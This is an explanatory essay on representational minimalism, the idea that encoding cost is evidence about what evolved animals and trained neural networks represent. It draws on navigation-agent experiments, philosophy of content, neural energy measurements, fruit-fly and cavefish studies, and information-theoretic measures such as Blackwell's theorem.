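# Representational minimalism: using encoding cost to infer what evolved and trained systems represent

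## What does representational minimalism claim?

Representational minimalism is the principle that, when several hypotheses about what a system represents explain its behaviour equally well, as they often do, the better first hypothesis is the one whose content takes the system the fewest resources to encode and use. It applies to nervous systems, which natural selection shaped, and by analogy to artificial neural networks, which training shapes. The label is not established, and philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers discuss the idea under other names, such as efficiency or minimum complexity.

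A robot that crosses a room without touching the walls might have an internal state that represents "obstacle ahead" and turn whenever that state is on. Or it might hold a map of the whole room and steer by its own position on it. Someone who only watches the robot avoid walls cannot tell which, but the map would take much more memory and computation. "Obstacle ahead" needs a single state with two settings. With a map, the robot has to record where every wall stands, keep track of its own position as it moves, and consult the map whenever it steers. An investigator who follows the principle starts with "obstacle ahead" and moves to the map only if the robot does something that "obstacle ahead" cannot explain.

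In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied a real version of this puzzle. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train simulated agents to reach given coordinates inside virtual replicas of real houses. The agents were blind and sensed only their own changes of position and heading. They still reached the goal in about 95% of attempts in houses new to them, and they spent most of each run close to a wall. A collision signal seems enough to explain this, since an agent could head for the goal and follow the wall whenever something blocked it. The agents' memory did contain such a signal. A simple classifier could detect from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether a move had ended in a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%.

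The collision signal did not explain how direct the routes were. A hand-written wall-follower, even with an oracle to tell it whether left or right was better, scored 46% on a measure that combines success with directness of route, while the trained agents scored about 63%. Wijmans and colleagues then copied one agent's memory of a journey into a second agent, which made the same journey without the first one's detours. They could also decode a detailed plan of the free floor space from the memory. So collision was a sensible hypothesis to test first, but it was incomplete, because the agents also had a map, which left out excursions and dead ends.

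### Three claims in one principle

Representational minimalism combines three claims: selection works against representations with a high encoding cost, a low encoding cost is therefore evidence about what a system represents, and encoding cost is relative to an ecology, meaning the environment, inputs and tasks under which the system was selected or trained.

The claim about selection is causal. Building, storing, updating and using a representation takes material, energy and time, and an organism that produces the same behaviour with less of these can use the rest elsewhere. Biologists can check whether this happened in a given lineage, and experimenters can check whether something similar happens in training.

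Inferring what a system represents from low encoding cost requires more than a pressure to reduce that cost. A variant with a lower encoding cost must have arisen for selection to favour, and the saving must have been large enough to matter. The investigator must also have considered the right candidates, and the low-cost candidate must be adequate, meaning it keeps every distinction the system's tasks require. A collision signal might be adequate for reaching the goal by following walls, but it is not adequate for the routes the blind agents took. The conclusion is therefore a defeasible hypothesis, reasonable to hold until specified further evidence overturns it.

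The blind agents also show why the ecology matters. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with a fixed coordinate system, it memorised the shortest routes and did not learn to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. Memorised routes, however little information they take to encode, are adequate only if the agent's world is a single house.

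The closest thing to a formal statement of the principle is a theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) about systems that predict the next word of a text. The theorem assumes a finite list of possible states of the world and an encoding that gives each state a code, which several states may share. Two states are equivalent if every training context has the same best prediction in both. An encoding allows the best possible predictions if and only if it never gives the same code to states that are not equivalent. Many encodings meet this condition, including the one that gives every state its own code. The least complex of them, measured by the entropy of the codes, merges all equivalent states and no others.

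Suppose a robot's room can be in eight states and its task depends only on whether the way ahead is clear. The robot then needs only two codes, one for clear and one for blocked. A different task would change which states are equivalent, and therefore the minimal adequate encoding. The theorem identifies this encoding but doesn't show that training produces it. Dalla Riva leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is biased strongly enough toward simplicity to produce it. The measure also counts only the distinctions an encoding keeps, not the effort of using them.

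### Vehicle and content

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour accordingly and can be wrong. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) applies the same test to the retina, which carries information from which one could calculate probabilities. That information doesn't represent the probabilities unless the brain uses it.

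Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, such as a firing pattern in a brain or a direction in a network's activation space, whose axes are the activity levels of the network's units. The content is what must be true for the representation to be accurate. Frances Egan illustrates the difference with an adding machine in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. Under a suitable mapping, we interpret two of the machine's physical states as 2 and 3, and together they cause a third state that we interpret as 5.

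Writing on neural networks often blurs the distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples in which researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for parts of a network connected by weights and sometimes for things in the picture, such as a dog's head. The dog's head is part of the content, and the unit or direction that encodes it is the vehicle.

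Encoding costs come from a representation's vehicle, the physical state that carries its content. Neurons use energy when they fire, a stored pattern takes up memory, and later circuits need time to read it. The content itself, such as "wall ahead", uses no energy. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* lists three properties that neuroscientists commonly want from a good neural representation: efficiency, usually measured in bits of information per spike; simplicity, meaning that later circuits can decode it easily; and convenience for the computations the brain has to perform. All three describe neural activity and what circuits can do with it.

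Representational minimalism thus draws a conclusion about content from facts about vehicles, although those facts only partly constrain content. A vehicle cannot carry more distinctions than it has distinguishable states, so a rich content needs a vehicle with many states. But the same content can have vehicles with very different encoding costs. A robot could store the layout of a room as a picture-like grid or as a short list of wall coordinates. "The cheapest content" is therefore shorthand for the content with the lowest encoding cost when each content is encoded in the most economical vehicle the system could have had. A content with a short name can still have a high encoding cost. "Chair" is one word, but picking out chairs from the light that falls on a retina takes a great deal of circuitry.

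### What makes a content the right one

The principle's meaning also depends on what gives a state its content, and philosophers disagree about that. The most widely developed answer is teleosemantics, a family of theories that tie content to function. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but their function is to pump, and a heart that fails to pump malfunctions. Similarly, teleosemantics holds that a state represents whatever it, or the mechanisms that produce and use it, were selected to deal with.

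Appealing to function explains how a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the case of Joan, who comes across a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If the function of her mental state is to indicate cats, Joan is mistaken, because a fox triggered it. If a belief simply represented whatever causes it, hers would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would be right.

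Most defenders of teleosemantics base functions on a history of selection, though not always natural selection over generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accept functions that come from learning or conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that a process that retains certain items and discards others is enough. Trained networks have no biological ancestors, so any teleosemantic account of them will need an extension of this kind.

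Teleosemanticists hold that a state's selection history fixes its content, so for them representational minimalism is a way of finding out what that content is. Encoding cost is evidence about the history, since selection would tend to favour whichever of two equally useful states has the lower cost, but it does not determine the content. If selection in fact favoured a map with a higher encoding cost, then the map is what the animal has.

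Often, however, the history fits several functions equally well, as in the long argument over what a frog's fly detector detects. Encoding cost can help choose between rival contents only if they need different vehicles, as an obstacle signal and a map do. It cannot decide between two descriptions of the same signal, because the cost is equal. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more radical objection, that teleosemantics accounts for a poorer relation between mind and world than content proper. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection succeeds only if the theory has to meet two separate demands: that contents be true or false, and that they be sensitive to how they present a thing.

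Egan takes the failure to settle on determinate contents as a reason to expect less of content. Her deflationary account treats four things as real: vehicles, the causal processes that run on them, the mathematical function they compute, and the regular correlations between internal states and the environment, which she calls the ecological component of a theory. Together these explain why a system succeeds. Talk of what a state represents is a gloss, an informal characterisation that the theorist adds for some explanatory purpose. The gloss is not arbitrary, since a theorist who read a system's states as share prices would have to show that they track the market. But no natural relation is enough by itself to make one gloss the true one. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan's 2026 summary of her book, adds that the same kind of state might have had another content,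 or none.

If Egan is right, only the part of the principle about vehicles concerns matters of fact. It is a factual question whether the blind agents' memory keeps the layout of a house, and whether a memory that stored less would have worked as well. The part about content becomes advice to theorists to use the simplest gloss that explains the behavior in question. For example, "collision" is enough to explain why an agent turned after a bump, but explaining a shortcut requires "map".

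A commenter on Egan's summary objected that a theorist cannot pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the system. Egan answered that theorists do describe the capacity they want to explain in interpretive terms, but that the explanation itself need not use them. The exchange matters for representational minimalism because it measures cost against tasks, and somebody has to decide what the tasks are. For most of the empirical work, it makes little difference whether one accepts Egan's view or teleosemantics. They differ when two contents share a vehicle and so cost the same. A teleosemanticist will still look to the system's history to decide between the contents, while Egan will look to the purpose of the explanation.

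### Principles it resembles

Ockham's razor advises us to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) uses a formal version, the minimum description length principle, which trades a model's fit to the data against its complexity. The paper extends this principle to concept learning, where a learner should add a new dimension to its concepts only when doing so shortens the total description. That is a standard for rational learning, whereas representational minimalism rests on a claim about the resources the system itself needed, so the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, "the robot has a map" is a short theory that predicts a lot, while a theory that lists a dozen separate reflexes is long and untidy, even though the reflexes may take far fewer resources to build.

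Noam Chomsky's minimalist programme in linguistics also concerns economy inside the organism. Its hypothesis is that a speaker's knowledge of language involves no extra steps in derivations, no extra symbols, and no representations beyond the conceptually necessary ones. The hypothesis is about the form of grammar, and the language faculty determines what counts as economical. The hypothesis includes no rule for deciding what an internal state represents and makes no reference to the demands of a particular environment.

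The name might also suggest that simple systems represent nothing. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey merged its camera images into a model of the world written in symbolic logic. By contrast, *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices with no division between central and peripheral systems. Many readers thought Brooks rejected all representation. A later historical article, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him protesting that he had rejected only the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence.

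Others go further. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, distinguishes the weaker claim that psychological explanations need not ascribe content to internal processes from the stronger claim that doing so is a confusion. Representational minimalism is compatible with the weaker claim but not the stronger, which would leave it no contents to compare. Schlosser (2020) describes a milder habit in empirical psychology of explaining behaviour without representations wherever possible. That is surely right in some cases. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at constant velocity, without working out where it will land.

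But doing without representations is not always more efficient. An essay excerpted in ArtsJournal's *It’s Really Weird, Evolutionarily Speaking, That Humans Make Mental Representations* gives the example of an animal facing traffic. Without a representation of large, fast-approaching objects, the animal would have to store one response for a red bicycle, another for a blue motorcycle, and so on. Schulz argues in *Efficient cognition* that decision making with representations is more efficient because it lets an organism adjust more easily when its environment changes.

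## Why would natural selection favour cheap representations?

The argument that selection favours representations that use less energy has four premises. First, nervous tissue uses energy that could otherwise go to growth, repair or offspring. Second, individuals differ in what their nervous systems encode and how, and their offspring inherit these differences. Third, an individual whose encoding produces the same behaviour with less energy leaves more offspring. Fourth, this advantage is large enough to outweigh the effect of chance on which animals breed. If all four are true, the encoding that uses less energy will tend to spread through the population.

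Suppose that some fish in a river distinguish sixteen levels of brightness and others only four, and that the finer distinctions never help them find food, escape predators or mate. Both kinds of fish behave equally well, but distinguishing sixteen levels takes more energy. Fish that distinguish only four can use the energy they save to produce more eggs, and after enough generations most of the population will descend from them. Biologists have good measurements of how much energy nervous tissue uses, but much less evidence about how much an animal saves by representing one thing rather than another.

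### What a signal costs

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin estimates that brains typically use 1 to 5% of the energy an animal consumes at rest. The share is about 20% in adult humans and reaches 60% in young children and in electric fish. In the grey matter of rodents, signalling uses about 65% of the energy, mostly for the electrical pulses that neurons fire and the currents these pulses trigger in receiving cells. The other 35% goes to maintenance, such as replacing worn-out molecules, and to keeping cells charged while they are silent. An animal can reduce the energy used for signalling by signalling less, but it can reduce most of the rest only by having less tissue.

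In 1998 Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson estimated the energy needed to transmit one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They recorded the voltage inside light-sensitive cells in the intact retina of a blowfly and measured how easily current crossed the cell membrane. From this they calculated how much ATP, the molecule that fuels most work in cells, the fly needed to pump ions back across the membrane. The BioNumbers database entry *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse* gives their figure for sending one bit across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as 10,000 ATP molecules. A bit carried by a whole light-sensitive cell took between one million and ten million.

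If the synapse figure held for the fish in the river, a fish that represented sixteen equally likely levels of brightness would need four bits, and so would use 40,000 molecules to send each message across a synapse. A fish that represented four levels would need two bits and use 20,000 molecules. The proportional saving would be smaller for a whole cell, because a cell also uses energy to stay ready to signal. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* reports recordings from four species of fly, in which a light-sensitive cell used about 20% of its maximum energy to stay ready in the dark. Because the cell needed this energy however little it transmitted, it used less energy per bit as it transmitted more bits.

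By these measurements, a bit takes the same resources to encode whatever it is about, whether an approaching bird or a leaf. The measurements support the claim that a content with more distinctions takes more resources to encode, but they give no reason to expect one content rather than another when both need the same number of bits.

### What flies pay to learn and remember

Saving energy matters to selection only if it changes how many offspring an animal leaves. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested this with fruit flies. They offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, and added bitter quinine to one of them. Hours later they offered both flavours without quinine and bred preferentially from the flies that still avoided the flavour that had been bitter. Within 20 generations the flies were markedly better learners.

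Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the better-learning populations consistently competed less well than larvae from control populations. Crossing the replicate populations with one another did not change this, so the cause is unlikely to be harmful mutations that built up by chance in each small population.

Other breeding experiments found the same trade-off in reverse. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies that had adapted to poor food over many generations had become worse learners. *Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) found that young flies from long-lived populations had almost 40% less learning ability, though the difference disappeared with age. All these results concern the ability to learn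 in general. The trade-off may have come from extra nervous tissue or from some unrelated effect of the same genes, so the results do not isolate the cost of any particular representation.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability to learn reduces the number of eggs flies lay. They kept cages of 100 flies short of food for 24 days. In half of the cages, they alternated quinine between the pineapple and the orange each day, so that the flies had to keep learning and unlearning. The other cages never contained quinine. From about day 12, flies from lines selected for learning laid fewer eggs in the quinine cages than in the others, and the gap grew. Flies from unselected lines, which hardly learned, showed no such decline, so the quinine alone probably did not cause it.

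The decline was statistically clear in only two of the five good-learning lines. By the end, however, egg-laying had fallen most in the lines that still learned best, with a correlation of −0.93 between learning and relative egg-laying. One explanation is that learning left the flies with less energy and protein for eggs. Another is that old and new memories interfered with each other, so the flies distrusted both flavours and held back their eggs. Such interference would reduce egg-laying even if storing memories took no energy. But if interference were the cause, egg-laying should have fallen most in the lines whose learning suffered most, and the opposite happened. Mery and Kawecki had no direct evidence that the flies had diverted energy from eggs to learning.

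Their next experiment compared two ways fruit flies can store the link between an odour and a shock. Flies have to make new proteins to form long-term memory, but not to form anaesthesia-resistant memory, which typically fades within four days, as *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* notes. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, found that forming long-term memories made flies less able to survive drying out, while anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect. When deprived of food and water, flies with new long-term memories died on average four hours, or 19%, sooner than control flies, according to Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's research.

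Both kinds of memory can link the same odour with the same shock, so this comparison comes closer than the breeding experiments to isolating the cost of a vehicle. It shows that durability is costly for flies, but not that some contents cost more than others. Flies also seem to treat the two forms as alternatives. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* describes mutants that cannot form long-term memories and remember less the more training they receive, presumably because the training still removes the less durable memory and nothing replaces it.

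Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To favor survival under food shortage, the brain disables costly memory*, found that starving flies save energy by no longer forming long-term memories of unpleasant events. Flies have to be hungry to form long-term memories of food, however, so a starving fly still forms the memories that could help it eat. Mice similarly encode what they see less precisely when food is scarce. In both cases the animals save energy by changing what they represent, or something close to that, but they do so as individuals adjusting to their circumstances, so neither case shows natural selection replacing one variant with another.

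Not every species shows a clear trade-off between learning and other traits. In *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitoid wasp, selection for fast learning produced only modest trade-offs, and *What are the costs of learning?* reports no sign over five days that better early memory weakened later memory. Watrobska (2026) compares the fruit-fly results, and a similar loss of survival in honeybees, with a bumblebee experiment that found no trade-off between investment in learning and reproductive success. Mery and Kawecki kept their flies short of food in 2004 because trade-offs are easier to detect under stress. A well-fed animal may be able to learn without having fewer offspring, and then selection has no difference in reproduction to act on.

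### What cavefish save without eyes

The Mexican tetra lives in both rivers and caves, and the cave form has lost its eyes. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy this saves by measuring how much oxygen the eyes and vision-related parts of the brain use in the river form (National Geographic, *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution*, 2015). Vision took 15% of the energy a 1-gram fish used at rest. This fell to 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain become smaller relative to the body as the fish grows.

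Visual distinctions do not help a fish do anything in total darkness, so an adequate encoding of its surroundings does not need any. The cavefish therefore fit the principle well, but they are only a crude test of it. A fish without eyes loses every visual representation at once, along with the upkeep of the tissue, so the 15% figure does not show which of two visual representations selection would favour in a fish that could still see.

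The energy saving also might not be why the eyes disappeared. According to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, few researchers have checked whether the caves are short of food, and Breder, who may have watched these fish in caves more than anyone, doubted that they are. Conditions may have been harsher when the fish first arrived. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that cave fish also lack the daily rise in metabolism that river fish have, which saves them 27% of their energy. This is consistent with a long history of scarcity, but it has no direct connection with what the fish represent.

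The alternative is drift, which is change in a population through chance rather than advantage. Mutations that damage the eyes do no harm in the dark, so they can accumulate until the eyes no longer work. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* favours this explanation for *Eigenmannia*, a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field. The cave population has lost its eyes but produces stronger fields, on average, than its neighbours at the surface, and such fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. The argument is that animals using this much energy cannot be short of food. But a blind fish needs its electric sense, and it could still benefit from saving the energy that eyes would use. Selection and drift can also work together. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* attributes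 the decline of a blind cave loach's vision genes partly to drift, and the greater activity of its smell genes to selection.

### When representing is the saving

Representations use resources, but as Schulz argues, they can also save them, because one general rule can replace many stored responses.

Suppose the animal facing traffic meets twenty kinds of fast-moving object in five kinds of place, and the best way to escape depends on the place. If it stores a separate response for every combination, it needs 20 × 5 = 100 responses. If it has a state that represents "large thing approaching fast", it needs twenty links from the look of an object to that state and five rules for how to escape in each place, twenty-five in total. A new kind of vehicle then adds one link instead of five responses. But if the best response were the same everywhere, the animal would need only twenty direct responses,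 while using the state would require twenty links and one rule.

An efficient way of producing behaviour can therefore include many representations, including abstract ones. Whether a representation saves resources depends on how many situations share it and how many different actions rely on it. Cockroaches run when their hairs detect a gust of air. Because this involves only one cue and one response, an intermediate representation of "predator" would save nothing.

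Animals might represent value for a similar reason. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) asks why an animal should have preferences, meaning internal states, conscious or not, that represent how much the available actions are worth in the present situation. An animal may have to choose between a waterhole with a predator nearby and a safer place with food but no water. Water, food and danger have no common unit, so the animal needs something like a single scale of value to trade them off efficiently.

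An animal can do without such a scale. A sea slug eats almost anything and would eat its own eggs, but it releases a hormone that suppresses feeding while it lays them, so it doesn't have to represent them as bad food. Spurrett accepts that such simple overrides work, but a fixed order of priorities wastes opportunities. An animal that always put safety before food would give up a large meal to avoid a negligible risk, even when starving.

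Representing value need not take much extra machinery. In experiments that Spurrett describes, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and earned juice for it. Before their eyes moved, activity in the neural circuits that direct eye movements varied with how much juice each movement was likely to earn. The monkeys needed those circuits anyway to move their eyes, and the circuits' activity also encoded value. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett adds that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. His evidence is that some reinforcement-learning programs learn good rankings of actions without any model of how the world works. He warns that this evidence needs care, because programmers often give such programs a description of their situation, which an animal would have to work out from its senses.

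Taken alone, the argument predicts that animals value every option on one consistent scale, but none do. Spurrett's explanation is that consistency would require too many resources. Neurons encode amounts relative to a shifting baseline, which makes good use of their limited capacity but loses the absolute amounts. As a result, adding a poor third option can shrink the represented difference between two better ones. Animals also simplify decisions by choosing a broad activity, such as foraging or resting, before choosing among the options within it. Several parts of the brain evaluate options at the same time, and their evaluations can conflict. An omnivore with an otherwise simple life might rank foods finely but use a crude threshold to switch between eating and fleeing. An animal's consistent choices among foods therefore don't show that it values everything on the same scale.

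### Backups, leftovers and chance

Neuroscientists accept that brains contain redundancy, so selection has not removed every representation that an animal could manage without. *Costs of Memory* (Dukas, 1999) explains why. Memories last only if the brain maintains them, because molecules decay, cells die and signals are noisy. An animal with extra information can recover from a loss.

Dukas gives the example of a bird that needs three landmarks to find a store of food and could memorise either three or six. Suppose it forgets each landmark with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If it memorises three, it remembers all of them 73% of the time (0.9³), so it loses its food more than one time in four. If it memorises six, it loses its food only when it forgets at least four, which happens about once in 800 times. Memorising six is worthwhile if the food this saves is worth more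 to the bird than the extra memory. That is more likely for a bird that lives on stored food through the winter than for one that rarely stores any. Dukas predicted that birds that depend more on stored food would memorise more landmarks for each store.

When Dukas wrote, nobody knew how much redundancy brains have or how much of a burden it is. Bird families that rely on spatial memory tend to have a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in it, but nobody had established what the extra tissue does. Dukas therefore had to argue from the burden of other tissues. Zebra finches, for example, are 7% heavier at dusk than at dawn and manoeuvre more than 30% more slowly. This shows that a small increase in weight can be dangerous, but the danger is the same whether the extra weight is brain tissue or fat. The evidence that comes closest to showing the drawbacks of accuracy itself is from a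 virus. Mutations can make the enzyme that copies its DNA more accurate, but the energy the enzyme uses rises exponentially with accuracy and the copying slows down. The ordinary virus has the less accurate enzyme, presumably because further accuracy isn't worth the extra energy and time.

Redundancy is compatible with representational minimalism if reliability is part of the task. The bird's task is to find its food even after some forgetting, and three landmarks are not enough for that. But this answer makes the principle harder to test, since its defenders could call any surplus insurance. They need independent evidence that the surplus protects against something that happens to the animal. Dukas suggested a suitable experiment, removing some of the landmarks around a store to see whether the birds can still find it. If they can, the extra landmarks in memory are a backup.

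Some surplus is left over from an animal's ancestors. New variants modify what the ancestors had, and a better design may be out of reach because every small step toward it makes the animal worse off. Animals also put old structures to new uses. Dukas notes that in the blind mole rat, the area of cortex that usually processes vision instead processes touch and other bodily sensations. The tissue still uses energy, but what it represents has changed, so an investigator who relied on its inherited anatomy would assign it the wrong content.

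Chance also limits how small an energy saving selection can reliably favour. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection outweighs chance, or drift, only if a variant's advantage in offspring is larger than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding animals. Vision uses 15% of a small tetra's resting energy. Suppose that one useless visual distinction accounts for a thousandth of that, or 0.015%, and, generously, that a fish without it leaves 0.015% more offspring. That advantage equals 1/(2N) when N is about 3,300, so in a smaller population mainly chance will decide whether the distinction stays. Even in a much larger population, a new variant that lacks the distinction has only about a 0.03% probability of spreading to every animal, roughly twice its advantage, because most new variants die out while they are still rare.

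Selection could thus remove the eyes from a small cave population yet leave every unnecessary distinction in the visual representations of a fish that still needs to see. Low cost is better evidence when the candidate representations differ greatly in cost, when the species has a large population, and when an unnecessary representation has had many generations to disappear. Where the candidates differ only slightly, the animal may well have the costlier one simply because its ancestors did.

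## How can the cost of a representation be measured?

Low cost is evidence about what an animal represents only if an investigator can tell which of two representations costs less. One could measure the number of bits a representation carries, the length of its description, the number of symbols and argument places in its structure, or the time and energy needed to use it. These measures can rank the same representations differently.

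Suppose an animal meets eight kinds of object, all equally likely. Each is small or large, moving or still, and light or dark. Only small moving objects are food, so the animal should eat two of the eight kinds and ignore the other six, which are harmful to eat. It could represent each object's size, motion and shade, or only whether to eat the object.

### Four measures of cost

The number of bits a code carries depends on how many categories it has and how often each occurs. The standard measure, entropy, is the average of log₂(1/p) over the categories, weighted by p, the probability of each category. The full code has eight equally likely categories, so it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The eat-or-ignore code has two categories, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so it carries (1/4 × 2) + (3/4 × 0.415) = 0.81 bits. When a code makes random errors, part of its variation is noise, so the better measure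 is mutual information, the average amount by which the code reduces uncertainty about the object.

Counting bits ignores which distinctions a code keeps. A code that separated large still objects from everything else would also carry 0.81 bits, but it would not help the animal decide what to eat. Marzen and DeDeo (2015) also note in *The evolution of lossy compression* that mutual information is only a lower bound on what a system must store. A signal with two settings has a capacity of one bit, and the animal could get close to 0.81 bits per object only by encoding many objects together. A larger omission is that information theory treats the encoder as a black box, so it ignores the processing that turns light on a retina into "eat" or "ignore", as the philosopher Martínez (2025) points out in *The information-processing perspective on representation*.

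Description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated code, can measure the encoder itself. A table that lists whether to eat each of the eight kinds of object specifies the animal's encoder in eight bits. The rule "eat if small and moving" specifies the same encoder and would take more than eight bits in most codes. But if objects had twenty binary features instead of three, the table would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, while the rule would be hardly any longer.

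A description often has two parts, a set of stored patterns and a record of the data in terms of those patterns. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) gives the example of a learner dividing the unbroken string "thedogbitesthedog" into words. The learner uses one unit of memory for each word in its vocabulary, one for each letter in those words, and one for each word in the resulting sequence. If every letter counts as a word, the total is 9 + 9 + 17 = 35. If the whole string is one word, the total is 1 + 17 + 1 = 19. The correct English words "the", "dog" and "bites" also total 19 (3 + 11 + 5). Using "thedog" and "bites" gives 2 + 11 + 3 = 16, the lowest of the four. This shortest description wrongly treats "thedog" as an English word because "the" never appears without "dog" in the string.

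There is no general method for finding the shortest description of something, so researchers often run a compression program and measure the size of the output. *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) warns that the most popular programs detect statistical repetition and miss other kinds of regularity. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but an ordinary compressor shortens them no more than it would random digits. Such compressors come closer to measuring entropy than description length.

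Syntactic cost comes from a representation's structure, such as the number of symbols and argument places it needs. "Small and moving" uses two symbols, each of which applies to one object. "Chasing" relates two objects, so an animal that represents it also has to keep track of which one is the chaser. Among ten objects, there are ten possible facts about which are moving but 90 about which is chasing which. Counting symbols doesn't measure how often the animal uses each symbol or how much circuitry it needs to apply it. Even a single symbol, such as "chair", can require a lot of circuitry.

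Time and energy are closest to what selection acts on, since a shortage of either can harm an animal directly, unlike a long description length. They are also the hardest to measure for a single representation. The measurements of flies and cavefish described above covered whole cells, synapses or the whole visual system. Time and energy also depend on the hardware, so a figure for a blowfly's eye is little help in estimating one for a mammal's cortex and no help for a computer chip. Measuring only the energy used while a representation is active also leaves out what it took to build and maintain the circuit.

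### When the measures disagree

A system that has to multiply whole numbers below 100 could store a table of all 10,000 products and find each answer in one step, or it could use a short program that adds one number to itself repeatedly, which may take up to 99 additions. The answers carry the same number of bits either way. The program has the shorter description, so a system with little memory should use it, but a system that must respond at once should use the table because it is faster.

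Engineers face the same choice when they store pictures. *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (Ding, Gorle and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods on photographs of 1,179,648 numbers each. The first trains a small neural network to output the colour at any position in one photograph, then stores the network's weights instead of the photograph. This takes far fewer numbers, but each photograph needs its own network, and networks with more layers take longer to train. The second method builds the picture from overlapping coloured blurs, each described by eight numbers. It is much faster to fit and display, but it needed about 10,000 blurs, or 80,000 numbers, to produce a sharp picture.

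The compact version was also fragile. When Ding and colleagues set the smallest half of a network's weights to zero, most of the picture's structure disappeared. An animal that loses cells and memories, as the food-storing bird does, might therefore do better with a longer encoding. General-purpose compressors show a similar trade-off between length and time. Bzip2 compresses better than several older methods but is considerably slower, according to *Training-free Measures Based on Algorithmic Probability Identify High Nucleosome Occupancy* (2017).

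Martínez therefore proposes that representations trade off three quantities: the bits they carry, the errors they allow, and the complexity of the machinery that encodes and decodes them. A representation is efficient if no alternative reduces one of these without increasing another. Many representations can be efficient in this sense. To single one out, an investigator needs a candidate that is lower than the others on all three quantities, or a way to convert bits, errors and machinery into a common unit.

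### Free information never hurts

If extra bits required no resources, the animal would have no reason to prefer the eat-or-ignore code to the full one. With the full code, it could still work out whether to eat or ignore something by merging categories, and it could disregard shade when shade didn't matter. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this.

Blackwell's theorem compares two signals about the state of the world. One way to compare them is to ask whether someone could produce the second signal by processing the first, for instance by merging categories or adding noise. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) uses this relation to define when one signal is less informative than another. Another way is to compare how well people can decide with each signal. In the version given by QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a signal is at least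 as informative as another if every Bayesian decision-maker (one who updates probabilities correctly and maximises expected payoff) can do at least as well with it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a similar definition, based on the risks that a statistician can attain with each experiment.

The theorem shows that the two comparisons always give the same result. If the second signal can be produced by processing the first, it cannot be more useful, because a person with the first signal can always imitate a person with the second. More surprisingly, if no amount of processing turns the first signal into the second, the second is better for some decision.

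It follows that, for an ideal decision-maker, a coarse code can beat a finer version of itself only if the finer version has a higher encoding cost. The theorem doesn't imply that more bits are always better, because two codes can keep different distinctions. In the preprint *When Does Less Information Pay?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) worked through every case in a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A code can group these states in 15 ways, and the three tasks are to name the first digit, name the second, and say whether they differ.

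A code that carries more bits can allow lower accuracy. Grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 gives a code that carries one bit and always identifies the first digit. Grouping 00 with 10 and keeping 01 and 11 separate gives a code that carries 1.5 bits on average but allows only 75% accuracy, because 00 and 10 begin with different digits. Neither code is a finer version of the other. In 135 comparisons where one code was a finer version of the other, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues found that the finer code allowed higher accuracy in 90 and equal accuracy in 45, as Blackwell's theorem requires.

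They also compared every pair of different codes, whether or not one refined the other, on seven combinations of the three tasks. Of the 735 comparisons, the code with less information allowed higher accuracy in 60 and the code with more did in 296. In the rest, the two codes carried equal information or allowed equal accuracy. These proportions depend on how one counts, and they don't estimate how often animals benefit from knowing less.

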